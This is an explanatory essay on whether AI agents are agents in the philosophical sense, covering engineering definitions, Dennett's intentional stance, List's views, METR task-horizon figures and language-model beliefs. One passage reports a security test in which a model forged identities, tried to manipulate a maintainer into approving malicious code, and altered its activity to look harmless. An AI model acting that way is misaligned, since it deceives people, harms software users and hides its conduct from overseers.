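# Are AI Agents Agents in the Philosophical Sense? Intelligent Agents, Corporate Agency and Responsibility

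## What it means to call an AI system an agent

An agent, in the broadest sense, is something that acts. Philosophers usually keep the word for beings that do things for reasons, and their standard example is an adult human. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) apply it much more widely, to any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Software companies have recently begun to sell "AI agents", most of them language models that run in a loop with access to other software and carry out multi-step tasks, such as tracing a fault in a program. Whether these products are agents in the philosophical sense is an open question. It matters in practice because blame, legal liability and human oversight all depend on some view of who or what acted.

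Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, describes how different senses of "agent" get mixed. AI researchers often speak of agents without presupposing subjectivity or moral responsibility, while philosophers typically mean members of a moral and political community. Public discussion moves between the two senses, crediting AI systems with "decisions", "choices" and even "intentions".

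### Three uses of the word

In AI research, an intelligent agent is anything that perceives an environment and acts on it. It doesn't need understanding or an inner life, and engineers judge it by how well it does on a stated measure. A chess program qualifies, and so does a thermostat, which reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off.

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts. A guest who throws his glass at the wall acts, but a guest whose glass falls because someone bumped his elbow does not. To mark this difference, Elizabeth Anscombe called an action intentional when it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. Donald Davidson then analysed the reason as a belief paired with a favourable attitude towards an outcome, and held that this pair both causes the action and makes sense of it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced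 AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the modern debate about intention to Anscombe and Davidson. Some philosophers require more of an agent. At the symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University argued that an agent must also pursue its own ends, whereas people assign AI agents their goals.

Lawyers and economists use "agent" to mean a representative. An estate agent, for example, sells a house for its owner, and a contract she signs within her authority binds the owner and usually not her. The owner is her principal, the person she acts for. Economists study what goes wrong in such arrangements when the agent has her own interests and the principal cannot watch everything she does. An agent in this sense is always the agent of somebody, so a man digging his own garden is not one, even though he is acting, because he represents nobody.

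A commercial AI agent attracts all three meanings at once. It fits the research definition without difficulty, its sellers offer it as something that will act on the customer's behalf, and its users describe it with the verbs they would use of a colleague. An argument can then change its subject without anyone noticing:

> This system is an agent.
> Agents answer for what they do.
> So this system answers for what it does.

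Each premise looks acceptable on its own. The first is true if "agent" has the meaning it has in AI research, but the second is plausible only for agents that can understand a duty and take blame for breaking it. Logicians call this shift in meaning equivocation, and keeping one meaning throughout exposes it. If "agent" means an intelligent agent, the second premise is false, since a thermostat counts as one and nobody holds it responsible for a cold room. If it means a morally responsible agent, the first premise assumes what is in dispute. If it means a representative, the argument is weaker still, because the principal is largely responsible for what the agent does.

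The same mistake can be made in the opposite direction, by reasoning that an AI system cannot deserve blame, so it is not an agent, so there is no need to worry about what it might do in pursuit of a goal. Fourie opens with a case that is evidence against the last step. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, reported on a security test of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. To reach its goal in the test, the model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several false identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Even if Mythos 5 is as blameless as a landslide, we need terms to describe this behaviour that we would not use for a landslide.

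### Five statuses that come apart

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed at the symposium that people stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and instead ask which capacities matter for the question at hand. The word "agent" can refer to at least five different statuses.

A thermostat is an *intelligent agent*, but little more. An *intentional agent* acts towards goals on the basis of belief-like and desire-like states. In the fuller definition that Fourie takes from the philosopher Christian List, it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. A dog that scratches at a cupboard because it smells food there fits this definition well. Calling a thermostat an intentional agent is a stretch, although some philosophers have done so.

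The dog is still not a *moral agent*, meaning an intentional agent that can be bound by moral duties and blamed for breaking them. Scolding a dog for stealing a sausage may change its behavior, but the dog has no understanding of property that it could have acted on.

A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Moral agency does not guarantee this status. Enslaved adults could keep or break promises even under slave codes that barred them from owning property or suing. Legal personhood does not guarantee much competence either. Fourie distinguishes it from legal agency, which is the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn who owns a house, for example, is a legal person but lacks the legal agency to sell it.

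A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can bear duties. Newborns and dogs are moral patients on almost any view. A company, though a legal person, is probably not a moral patient. Its collapse may wrong employees and creditors, but few people believe it also wrongs the company.

| | Intelligent agent | Intentional agent | Moral agent | Legal person | Moral patient |
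|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | no, on most views | no | no | no |
| Dog | yes | yes | no | in a few places, in part | yes |
| Newborn | yes | at most in rudiments | no | yes | yes |
| Company | yes | disputed | disputed | yes | no, on most views |
| Adult human | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The statuses do not form a hierarchy in which each requires the one below it. The newborn has the two statuses on the right of the table but lacks moral agency, and the dog is a fuller intentional agent than the newborn but has a weaker legal position. Each status must therefore be argued for separately in the case of an AI system. Fourie concludes from this that an entity need not meet the demanding conditions of moral agency for its actions to have legal consequences, so lawmakers can consider what legal position an AI system should have before philosophers agree on its moral one.

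Corporations are a familiar example of non-human entities that people already treat as agents. They own property, make contracts, and sue in their own name. List goes further and argues that suitably organised firms, courts and states really have goals, and that agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". If he is right about firms, lacking a living body is not enough to rule out AI agency.

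### How a present AI agent works

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece, using numerical settings that its developers fixed by training. On its own, the model produces one answer and stops. A second, much more ordinary program, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, runs the model repeatedly so that it can carry out longer tasks.

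Suppose that a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The work goes roughly as follows.

1. The harness puts together the instructions. These include standing text from the company that supplies the agent, the programmer's request, and a list of tools with a description of each: a search function, a way to open and edit files, a way to run programs.
2. The model processes this text and produces more. The new text may contain some working-out, and it ends with a request for a tool, for instance a search of the shop's code for the payment function.
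3. The harness checks that its settings permit the request, runs the search, and adds the result to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and produces the next request, perhaps to open a file or to run a test.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final report in place of a request, the harness reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it.

The accumulating text is the agent's working memory. The model's settings ordinarily stay the same during the task, so anything missing from the text has no effect on the next step. The text has a maximum length, so many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary, or let the model write notes to a file and read them later. A new run without those notes has no record of the earlier one. "Agent" refers to this whole arrangement, while the same model without the loop and the tools is called a chatbot.

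An agent's tools can include other agents. In One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Ethan Mollick describes giving a couple of sentences of suggestions to an "orchestrator" agent running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which started other agents, instructed them, and passed their results back to him. In minutes he had research, graphs, layouts and citations that he estimates would have taken him hours, as well as a correction to his title, in which he had miscounted the months. Mollick supplied the purpose and chose among the results, while the model generated almost every intermediate aim, including what each subordinate agent should look for.

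### How long a task an AI agent can carry out

In engineering, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it works without step-by-step human direction. The length of task it can finish is a measure of this autonomy, and shows how much now happens between human instructions. But task length does not settle whether the agent acts for its own reasons. Cossette-Lefebvre warns that sophisticated behaviour alone leaves the question of agency open, and this applies to long tasks as much as to short ones.

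METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figure. Its researchers timed human experts on a set of software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and estimated the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this the 50% time horizon. Task length is measured by how long the human experts take, so an agent may finish far sooner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for the leading models. According to Mollick, the horizon had reached 17 hours by April 2026, and METR then said that its methods could no longer measure the newest models accurately.

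METR's staff had already cautioned against reading such numbers literally. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the test set contained few very long tasks, and that for many of those METR had only guessed how long a human would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes her colleague David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that called for judgment, and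 when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

Figures from inside a company are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the shares were 23% and 13%. OpenAI also reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applies a stricter standard of 80% success. He calculates that agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he allows for unclear requests and faulty tools, and of about nine minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, agents had reached 80% success on four-hour tasks by early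 2026.

Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while office work depends on other people and its goals change along the way. OpenAI's numbers are the company's estimates of its own product, but they are recent and concern real work, so they are the better guide to what an AI agent can currently do unattended. By these estimates, an agent can do a few hours of skilled work slightly less than half the time.

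## The intelligent agent as artificial intelligence defines it

The broad research sense of "agent" follows the definition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* first appeared in 1995. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through actuators. People perceive with their eyes and act with their hands, and robots use cameras and motors. A program takes in keystrokes and files, and acts by writing files or displaying something on a screen. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies the same definition to current AI agents, which act through their tools. An agent looking for double charges in a shop's code, for example, perceives the search results and acts by editing files.

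### From percepts to actions

A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment. An agent function assigns an action to every possible history of percepts:

> f : P∗ → A

Here P is the set of possible percepts, P∗ is the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A is the set of actions. Russell and Norvig's simplest example is a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares. Under its function, the cleaner sucks up the dirt if the current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square.

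The agent function describes behaviour, while the agent program produces it on a real machine. In principle the program could be a table that lists an action for every history. For chess the table would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build it. If it existed, though, it could have the same agent function as a program that finds its moves by looking ahead. Russell and Norvig write that anyone who specifies the function has said "more or less everything there is to say about the agent". That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to compare results, but someone asking whether a system acts for reasons would also want to know how it gets from percept to action.

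To judge an agent, the designer chooses a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through. The choice is easy to get wrong. If the measure rewards the amount of dirt collected, a vacuum cleaner can score well by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, so Russell and Norvig recommend rewarding a clean floor instead. A rational agent is then one that selects, for each history, the action with the highest expected score, given its percepts and its built-in knowledge:

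> EV(a) = Σ P(o | h, a) × V(o)

For each possible outcome o of an action a, we multiply its score V(o) by its probability given the history h and the built-in knowledge, then add up the results.

### A cleaning robot and two rooms

Suppose a robot has enough battery to clean one of two rooms. Its designer awards 4 points for cleaning room A if it is dirty, 10 points for cleaning the larger room B if it is dirty, and nothing for visiting a clean room. The designer also subtracts 1 point for the electricity used in A and 2 points for the electricity used in B. From past visits, the robot's program estimates a 90% chance that A is dirty and a 50% chance that B is.

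- Room A: 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6
- Room B: 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.0

The rational choice is room B. Even if B turns out to be clean and the robot loses 2 points, its choice was rational, because rationality depends on the expected score, not the actual one. The rational choice also depends on what the robot has already perceived. If its camera recorded somebody mopping room B an hour ago, the chance of dirt there might fall to 30%. The expected score for B would then drop to 1.0, and the robot should go to A.

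Now suppose the robot can first check room B from the corridor, but loses half a point for doing so. Half the time it will find dirt and gain 8 points by cleaning B, and half the time it will find B clean and go to A instead, which is worth 2.6. The average is 5.3, or 4.8 after subtracting the half point, which is higher than the average for going straight to either room. Russell and Norvig count this kind of information gathering as part of rationality.

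A rational agent does not have to do any of this arithmetic. The one-line vacuum cleaner's program contains no goal, probabilities or scores, but it is rational if it earns a point for each clean square at each step, clean squares stay clean, and it knows the layout but not where the dirt is. If the designer starts deducting a point for every movement, the vacuum cleaner becomes irrational even though its program has not changed, because it keeps travelling between two clean squares. Rationality in this sense depends on how well a system's behaviour fits a performance measure, which somebody else has usually chosen. Other designs do store a goal or a utility function, which is an internal version of that measure, and this makes them easier to redirect.

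### Narrower definitions

Other researchers wanted a definition that excluded more. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, considered defining an agent by autonomous, rational action, but rejected the idea because even a transistor would qualify. They also considered requiring explicit symbolic reasoning. That would exclude transistors and thermostats, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed impressively without it.

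A year later, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, separated two notions. In the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it responds in good time to changes in its environment;
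- initiative, which they call pro-activeness: it pursues goals and does not merely respond.

The strong notion adds that the designer builds or describes the system using concepts we normally apply to people, such as belief, knowledge, intention and obligation. This requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because describing the system in these terms is enough. Wooldridge and Jennings cite the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch described as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but useless, since we already have a simpler explanation of how a switch works.

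The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture builds the strong notion into the program, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as commitments to plans. The program keeps separate records of its information about the world (beliefs), the outcomes it could pursue (desires) and the plans it has adopted (intentions), although calling a record a "belief" does not show that the program believes anything. At each step it updates the beliefs, checks whether the current plan still makes sense, and either carries out the next part or adopts another plan. A BDI robot committed to cleaning room B won't recalculate everything just because it passes a few crumbs on the way, but it will drop the plan if it finds the door locked. Adopting a plan saves computing time and makes the robot's behaviour steadier.

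To separate agents from ordinary software, Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) defines an agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for somebody to call it again. A spell checker that you start by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors your typing and corrects mistakes as you go might qualify. The agenda can consist of goals that a designer put there, so Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent, along with a bacterium. Cossette-Lefebvre's requirement that an agent pursue its own ends is stricter.

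In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, the agent is one half of a formal model. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the cycle. At time t the agent receives a representation of the current state, sₜ, and performs one of the actions available in that state, aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, rₜ₊₁, which is a number, and faces a new state, sₜ₊₁. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that brings in as much reward as possible over time. Researchers often give later rewards less weight:

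> rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1

Suppose the cleaning robot starts with the estimates above, 2.6 for room A and 3.0 for room B, and learns by moving a room's estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives there. It enters room B, finds it clean, and receives −2. This reward is 5 below the estimate for B, so the estimate falls by 0.5 to 2.5, and the robot now favours room A. Designers usually make such a system try the option with the lower estimate now and then, so that one bad visit doesn't make it avoid room B permanently.

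In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily, so the boundary between agent and environment is not the robot's casing. They add that a whole animal or robot contains many reinforcement-learning agents as well as other components. Philosophers disagree about whether learning from reward produces agency in any fuller sense.

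### The definitions tested on five cases

The table applies these definitions to a thermostat, a chess program, a chatbot that only answers, an AI agent with tools, and a firm.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | AI agent with tools | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | no | doubtful | no | yes | only if we drop "computer system" |
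| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | no | doubtful | no | yes, if described in mental terms | only if we drop "computer system" |
| Franklin and Graesser | yes | yes, during a game | doubtful | yes | yes |
| BDI | no | usually no | no | loosely | loosely |
| Reinforcement learning | no | if it learns from reward | in training, if at all | in training, if at all | only as a model |

The thermostat reacts, but it communicates with no other agent and takes no initiative, so it does not meet the weak notion of agency. The chess program pursues a win over many moves, but it communicates only through those moves. Most chess programs are also not BDI agents, because they search afresh at each turn instead of committing to a plan. Some, such as AlphaZero, fit the reinforcement-learning definition exactly during training, when they played against themselves for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a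 loss.

It is unclear whether the chatbot is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. A single answer resembles a run of the payroll program, but in a long conversation each answer influences the user's next message. Developers often use rewards to train language models, but a trained model ordinarily does not learn from reward while it works. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes a corresponding change in engineering, from training policies to writing prompts and connecting tools.

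Russell and Norvig's definition counts all five cases as agents. Franklin and Graesser showed that it also makes every program an agent if we count receiving input as sensing and producing output as acting. Their own definition excludes much software but still includes the thermostat. Under the stricter definitions, the table has a "no" for the chatbot and a "yes" for the AI agent, although both can contain the same model and differ only in a loop and some tools. It is hard to see how adding these could make a model that understands nothing understand its task.

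Bent (2025) reports in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that companies still disagree about what counts as an agent. Anthropic describes agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software company LangChain requires only that a model decide which step an application runs next, known as its control flow. Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must make lasting, measurable changes to its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state across interactions. A thermostat and a chatbot that only maps an input to an output both fail because they do not plan. A coding agent that edits files and keeps notes between sessions meets all three requirements.

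### What the concept was for

Russell and Norvig call the concept of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization", and they did not intend it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and chooses to display "4", but they point out that this description wouldn't help anyone understand calculators.

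The concept of an agent helps designers specify and compare systems. Before building an automated taxi, for example, they write down its performance measure (safety, speed, legality, comfort, profit), its environment (roads, traffic, pedestrians, customers), its actuators and its sensors. They can then run two quite different programs through the same simulated streets and compare their average scores. The concept also helps them decide how to model other things on the road. Russell and Norvig suggest that the taxi's designer treat another vehicle as an agent if its behaviour is best described as maximising a measure that depends on what the taxi does. Otherwise the designer can treat it as a physical object, like a leaf blowing in the wind. Russell and Norvig likewise leave a disease out of the list of agents in medical diagnosis, because modelling it as one isn't useful.

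None of this settles whether a system's goals are its own. The designer normally supplies the performance measure, and in a learning agent Russell and Norvig put the standard of success outside the agent so that it cannot alter the standard to suit its behaviour. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports the related criticism that language-model systems have no goals independent of their prompts. But the outside source of these goals cannot be the whole objection, because Russell and Norvig also describe pain and hunger as hard-wired performance standards in animals, and no animal chose those. If people own their goals in a way AI systems do not, the difference probably lies in what people can do with the goals they were given. A hungry person, for example, can decide to fast. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points in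 this direction when it says that humans can evaluate and modify their own learning.

The concept also does not settle whether a system understands its goals, since the one-line vacuum cleaner is rational without representing any. It does not settle who is to blame for what the system does. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) attributes agency to algorithmic systems but states that this "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans". Bent measures "agenticness" and avoids the word "agency" to keep such questions separate.

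### Whether the engineering concept is enough

One could accept all these limits and still argue that some AI systems are agents in the full sense of the word, because agency never required more than the engineers describe:

An agent is a distinct system that originates its own actions and adapts them in pursuit of a goal. Some AI systems do this, so they are agents, whatever other features they lack.

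The first premise comes from outside engineering. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take their four conditions for agency largely from work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and find similar definitions in biology and philosophy. An AI agent with tools seems to meet these conditions. Defenders can also ask what such an agent lacks. Wooldridge and Jennings cite a 1990 master's thesis by Shardlow, who searched cognitive science for whatever an agent has beyond beliefs and desires and found no unified account of it. But that result is more than thirty years old, and the lack of an agreed account is weak evidence that agents have nothing beyond beliefs and desires.

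The usual reply is that calling something an agent is a modelling choice. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that each of the four conditions depends on a decision by the observer. We have to decide where the system ends, since an AI agent could be the model alone, the model with its harness, or both plus any subordinate agents. Whether the system originates its actions depends on which variables we include in our causal account. Whether it adapts depends on what we count as adaptation, because a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs even though the rule itself never changes.

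Goals are the hardest case, because behaviour alone never determines what a system's goal is. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and we could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues cite a mathematical result from research on inferring goals from behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, every action is equally good, so this "goal" is consistent with anything a system does. We need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out trivial goals like these.

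Abel and colleagues overstate the case when they call these choices arbitrary. They offer a philosophical argument but no formal proof, and some descriptions are clearly better than others. *Agents and Devices* (2018) shows how to compare them. It starts from the claim that we can describe any physical system either as an agent pursuing goals or as a device responding mechanically to its inputs. The method finds the goal and the mechanical rule that each best explain the observed behaviour, allowing for occasional errors in both, and calculates how probable each makes that behaviour. If the behaviour is eight times as probable on the goal description, and we began with no preference, the probability that we should call the system an agent is 8/9, or about 89%. The answer still depends on our starting assumptions and on which goals and rules we consider, but the observed behaviour also constrains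 it.

The reply also applies to people. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. If dependence on a frame disproved agency, it would disprove human agency too. A sceptic about AI agency therefore needs to identify some other difference between AI systems and people, such as understanding or having ends of one's own. Defenders of AI agency also need more than this argument, because it establishes agency only in a sense that may also cover a bacterium, which we don't expect to give reasons for what it does. Anyone who infers from the argument that a coding agent should have known better than to delete a file also needs a premise about what the system understands.

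## Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

Anyone who complains that a coding agent should have known better is ascribing beliefs to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we judge whether we are entitled to do this by asking how best to predict what the system will do. We can apply this test without first finding out what beliefs are made of.

Dennett distinguished three stances we can take to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict a chess computer's next move from the laws of physics and the exact state of its chips. This works in principle for anything, but nobody could do it during a game. From the *design stance*, we assume the computer works as its makers intended and predict the move from its program, much as we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without opening it. This takes less work, but the prediction goes wrong if the machine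 has a fault. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the computer as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe about the position, assume it wants to win, and predict the move that makes sense given both. A player who knows nothing about chips or programs can use this stance to predict that the computer will capture an undefended queen.

Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is, by definition, an intentional system. The adverbs matter because we can ascribe a goal to almost anything. *Agents and Devices* discusses his example of a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give us the whole path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to 20 degrees" are about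 equally simple. The clearest case for the intentional stance is AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers with no apparent pattern, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

### The argument for AI agency

Applied to AI, Dennett's test yields a short argument:

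> If we can usefully and richly predict something's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, it is an intentional agent.
> We can predict the behaviour of some AI systems in this way.
> So some AI systems are intentional agents.

The second premise is easy to support. Suppose the agent looking for double charges in a shop's code has just found the payment function in two files. If we ascribe to it the goal of finding the fault and the belief that the function is in those files, we can predict that it will open them, run a test, and look elsewhere if the test finds no fault. We can also predict its mistakes. If somebody renames one of the files during the task, the agent will probably try to open it under the old name, because that name is still in its working text. Nobody could make these predictions by working through the model's billions of numerical settings by hand.

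Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, which seems to make agency depend on the observer. A being that could track every particle in a human body would predict us from the physical stance and have no use for our beliefs and goals, so the premise seems to imply that we are not agents to that being. It also seems to imply that an old lift is an agent to a child who can predict it only by supposing that it is sometimes in a bad mood. Dennett answered that the all-calculating being would miss real patterns in our behaviour. Many people still find it odd to define a capacity by how well somebody else can predict whatever has it.

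List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's test but treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think it exists only in their explanations. This change makes the first premise weaker and more plausible, but it also makes the conclusion probable at best. The premise is now that if we can explain a system well only by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, we have good evidence that it is an intentional agent.

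The two views differ when the evidence is misleading. Suppose somebody could build the table with a good chess move for every history. We could predict its play very well by assuming that it wants to win, so it would be an intentional system on Dennett's definition. But the table only pairs histories with moves and probably represents neither the position nor a goal, so on List's view our successful predictions would have misled us. His version therefore makes a system's internal workings relevant, as well as its behaviour.

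A critic may still object that an AI system is really just a mechanism and that talk of its beliefs is a handy shortcut. List replies that the same thing can be described correctly at several levels. A computer runs a spreadsheet while electricity flows through its chips, and a voter chooses the party she prefers while neurons fire in her brain. If a complete mechanical description ruled out agency, humans wouldn't be agents either. This reply removes the objection, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system is correctly described as having beliefs.

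### The thermostat and the chess computer

List also argues that we should regard a system as an agent that makes choices only when doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternative, not whenever an intentional explanation is available. He needs this requirement for an account of free will, of which intentional agency is one condition. A one-line rule about temperature explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to switch on the heating adds nothing to the explanation.

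List reaches the same verdict on the chess computer. We could say that it considers the legal moves and chooses the one that scores best on its objective function, the formula it uses to rate positions. We could also say that the board has a set of possible states, and that a fixed rule takes each state to the next. The second description mentions no choices, and List thinks it explains the play just as well. Calling the computer an agent would credit it with richer capacities than it plausibly has.

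List's view is harder to accept here than for the thermostat. A rule that takes each position to the next must either list every position (there are far too many) or choose the next position that scores best. The second option reintroduces the goal, as List acknowledges in a footnote. He could point to the program itself, which is finite and explains every move, but following it by hand through one game could take longer than a lifetime. So whether the non-agential explanation is "simpler" depends on whether we mean shorter to write down or easier to use. AlphaGo's policy network presents the same difficulty, and *Agents and Devices* favours the intentional description of it.

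List adds that a system may be so complex that we can't in practice explain it without ascribing beliefs and goals to it, and that we could then treat it as we treat people. Complexity can't be enough by itself, because ascribing beliefs and goals also has to succeed where other explanations fail. It doesn't help with the weather, which is also too complex to calculate exactly.

### Calculating whether a system is an agent

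The comparison of goals and mechanical rules in *Agents and Devices* puts numbers in place of "simpler" and "better". Let x be the record of everything a system perceived and y the record of everything it did. We work out how probable y is under each kind of description:

> D = Σ w(d) × P(y | x, d)
>
> G = Σ w(g) × P(y | x, g)

D is an average over possible devices. Each device d is a rule that takes what the system has perceived and done so far to its next action, possibly with some randomness. G is an average over possible goals. For each goal g, we assume that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching g and occasionally makes an error. The weights w(d) and w(g) express how plausible we found each rule or goal beforehand, and each set of weights adds up to 1. If we started out with no preference between "agent" and "device", Bayes' rule gives:

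> P(agent | x, y) = G / (G + D)

The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible rules even without randomness. An agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon, so there are only four possible goals.

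In one run the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The results, which *Agents and Devices* reports as logarithms, work out as follows:

- On the agent description, the probability of exactly these moves is about 1 in 82,000.
- On the device description, it is about 1 in 77 million.
- The moves are therefore about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent.
- The probability that it is an agent is 940/941, or about 99.9%.

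An agent doesn't have to be efficient. In another run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the calculation still strongly favoured "agent", because the balloon was hard to get to. For a triangle that followed the walls, the calculation favoured "device". The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" explains its behaviour, so there is no need to say that it wanted to avoid the walls.

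In another run, the triangle made 100 random moves, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have made the sequence about 20 times as probable as the device description did. The formula compares only two kinds of description, so one of them can get a high probability without explaining the moves.

In the other run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the calculation required agents to keep a single goal throughout, this behaviour favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. Once agents could change goals occasionally, the same behaviour favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

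The dependence on an observer is less damaging because two observers who agree on the rules, goals and weights must also agree on the answer. But agreeing on them is much easier with four balloons than with a language model. A coding agent's goal might be to repair the shop's software, to make the tests pass, or to produce a report that satisfies the programmer. An observer would predict the same actions from each of these goals most of the time, and different actions only in unusual situations, such as when the agent can edit the tests.

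### Whether language models have beliefs

A well-known objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Developers train the model to reduce a loss function, which measures how far its predictions are from the text that actually comes next. As List presents the objection, the outputs fit the inputs statistically, but they may not reflect any stable internal state. A belief should be fairly stable, but the model can give opposite answers to different users or change its answer when the question changes slightly.

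List draws his answer from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argued in 2025 that training a system to predict text does not prevent it from forming beliefs and may well encourage it. People solve many problems, such as finding a way from Prague to Toronto, better with an accurate picture of the world. A program trained to continue text about journeys might also do better with such a picture. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore call the question of whether it has one "largely an empirical matter". This seems a sound reply to anyone who thinks the training method settles the question, but it leaves open whether any existing model has beliefs.

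Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found evidence in 2023 that language models internally represent where places are and when events happened. These representations stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt changed, and were unified across different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks. The researchers also found individual "space neurons" and "time neurons" that reliably encoded coordinates. They concluded cautiously that the models had the basic ingredients of a world model. A system that only parroted text would need no such internal map. But the map can function as a belief only if it also guides what the system does, and finding coordinates inside a model doesn't establish that.

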